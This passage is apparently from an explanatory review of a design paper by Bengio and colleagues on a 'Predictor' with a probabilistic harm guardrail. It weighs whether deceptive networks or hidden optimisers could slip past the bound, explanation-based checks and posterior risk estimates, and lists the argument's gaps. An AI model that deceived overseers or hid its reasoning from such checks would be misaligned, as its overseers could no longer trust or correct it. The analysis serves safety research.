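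This reply is correct about the theorem, but it depends mostly on the value of R. Bengio and colleagues estimate R by counting patterns of answers, very few of which are harmful in a coordinated way. The simplicity argument about deceptive models uses description length in bits instead, and by that measure deceptive networks might be a large share of those that predict well. Random networks needn't produce every pattern of answers equally often, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate could fail if harmful patterns turned out to be common among networks with similar losses. The theorem doesn't address how common they are, so it doesn't settle whether the bound is reassuring.

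As a second safeguard, the Predictor has to support difficult answers with explanations in ordinary language, and it also scores the steps of these explanations. A hidden optimiser would have to either show up in the explanations or produce inconsistent answers, which raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, since a network might contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

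### What the safety argument assumes

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so it doesn't cover a mistaken posterior. The data might not contain enough information to recognise a hazard, or somebody might have chosen the data or the prior to produce harmful answers. The agents in the universal prior raise a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues reply that if an explanation involving malicious agents came to dominate, people could find it by asking the Predictor to explain its data. Such an explanation would also raise the predicted risk of harm, which would make the guardrail stricter. This would help against agents whose plans show up in the forecasts of harm, but less so if the agents also supply those forecasts, as they do in the original argument.

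The argument also assumes that the guardrail would work over a whole deployment if it followed the exact posterior. Many forecasts could each pass the check and still add up to serious harm, so developers would have to verify this assumption for each use. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computation, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that affect one another. The last exclusion matters for the two newspapers, because the bound for one Predictor doesn't cover copies of it that forecast each other's effects.

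This remedy deals with outer misalignment more fully than the others, because it forbids selection for influence at every stage of training and leaves the choice between accurate forecasts to people. It also offers an untested reason for optimism about inner misalignment. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by training many networks from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. The test would refute the claim that R is small if it found many dangerous networks, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

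The paper describes a design but doesn't report a trained system. Unlike forecasters such as the 14-billion-parameter Polymarket model, the Predictor wouldn't start from a language model already trained on ordinary text. However, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on labelled data with their objective, which could provide early evidence on whether the approach makes models safer and better at reasoning.
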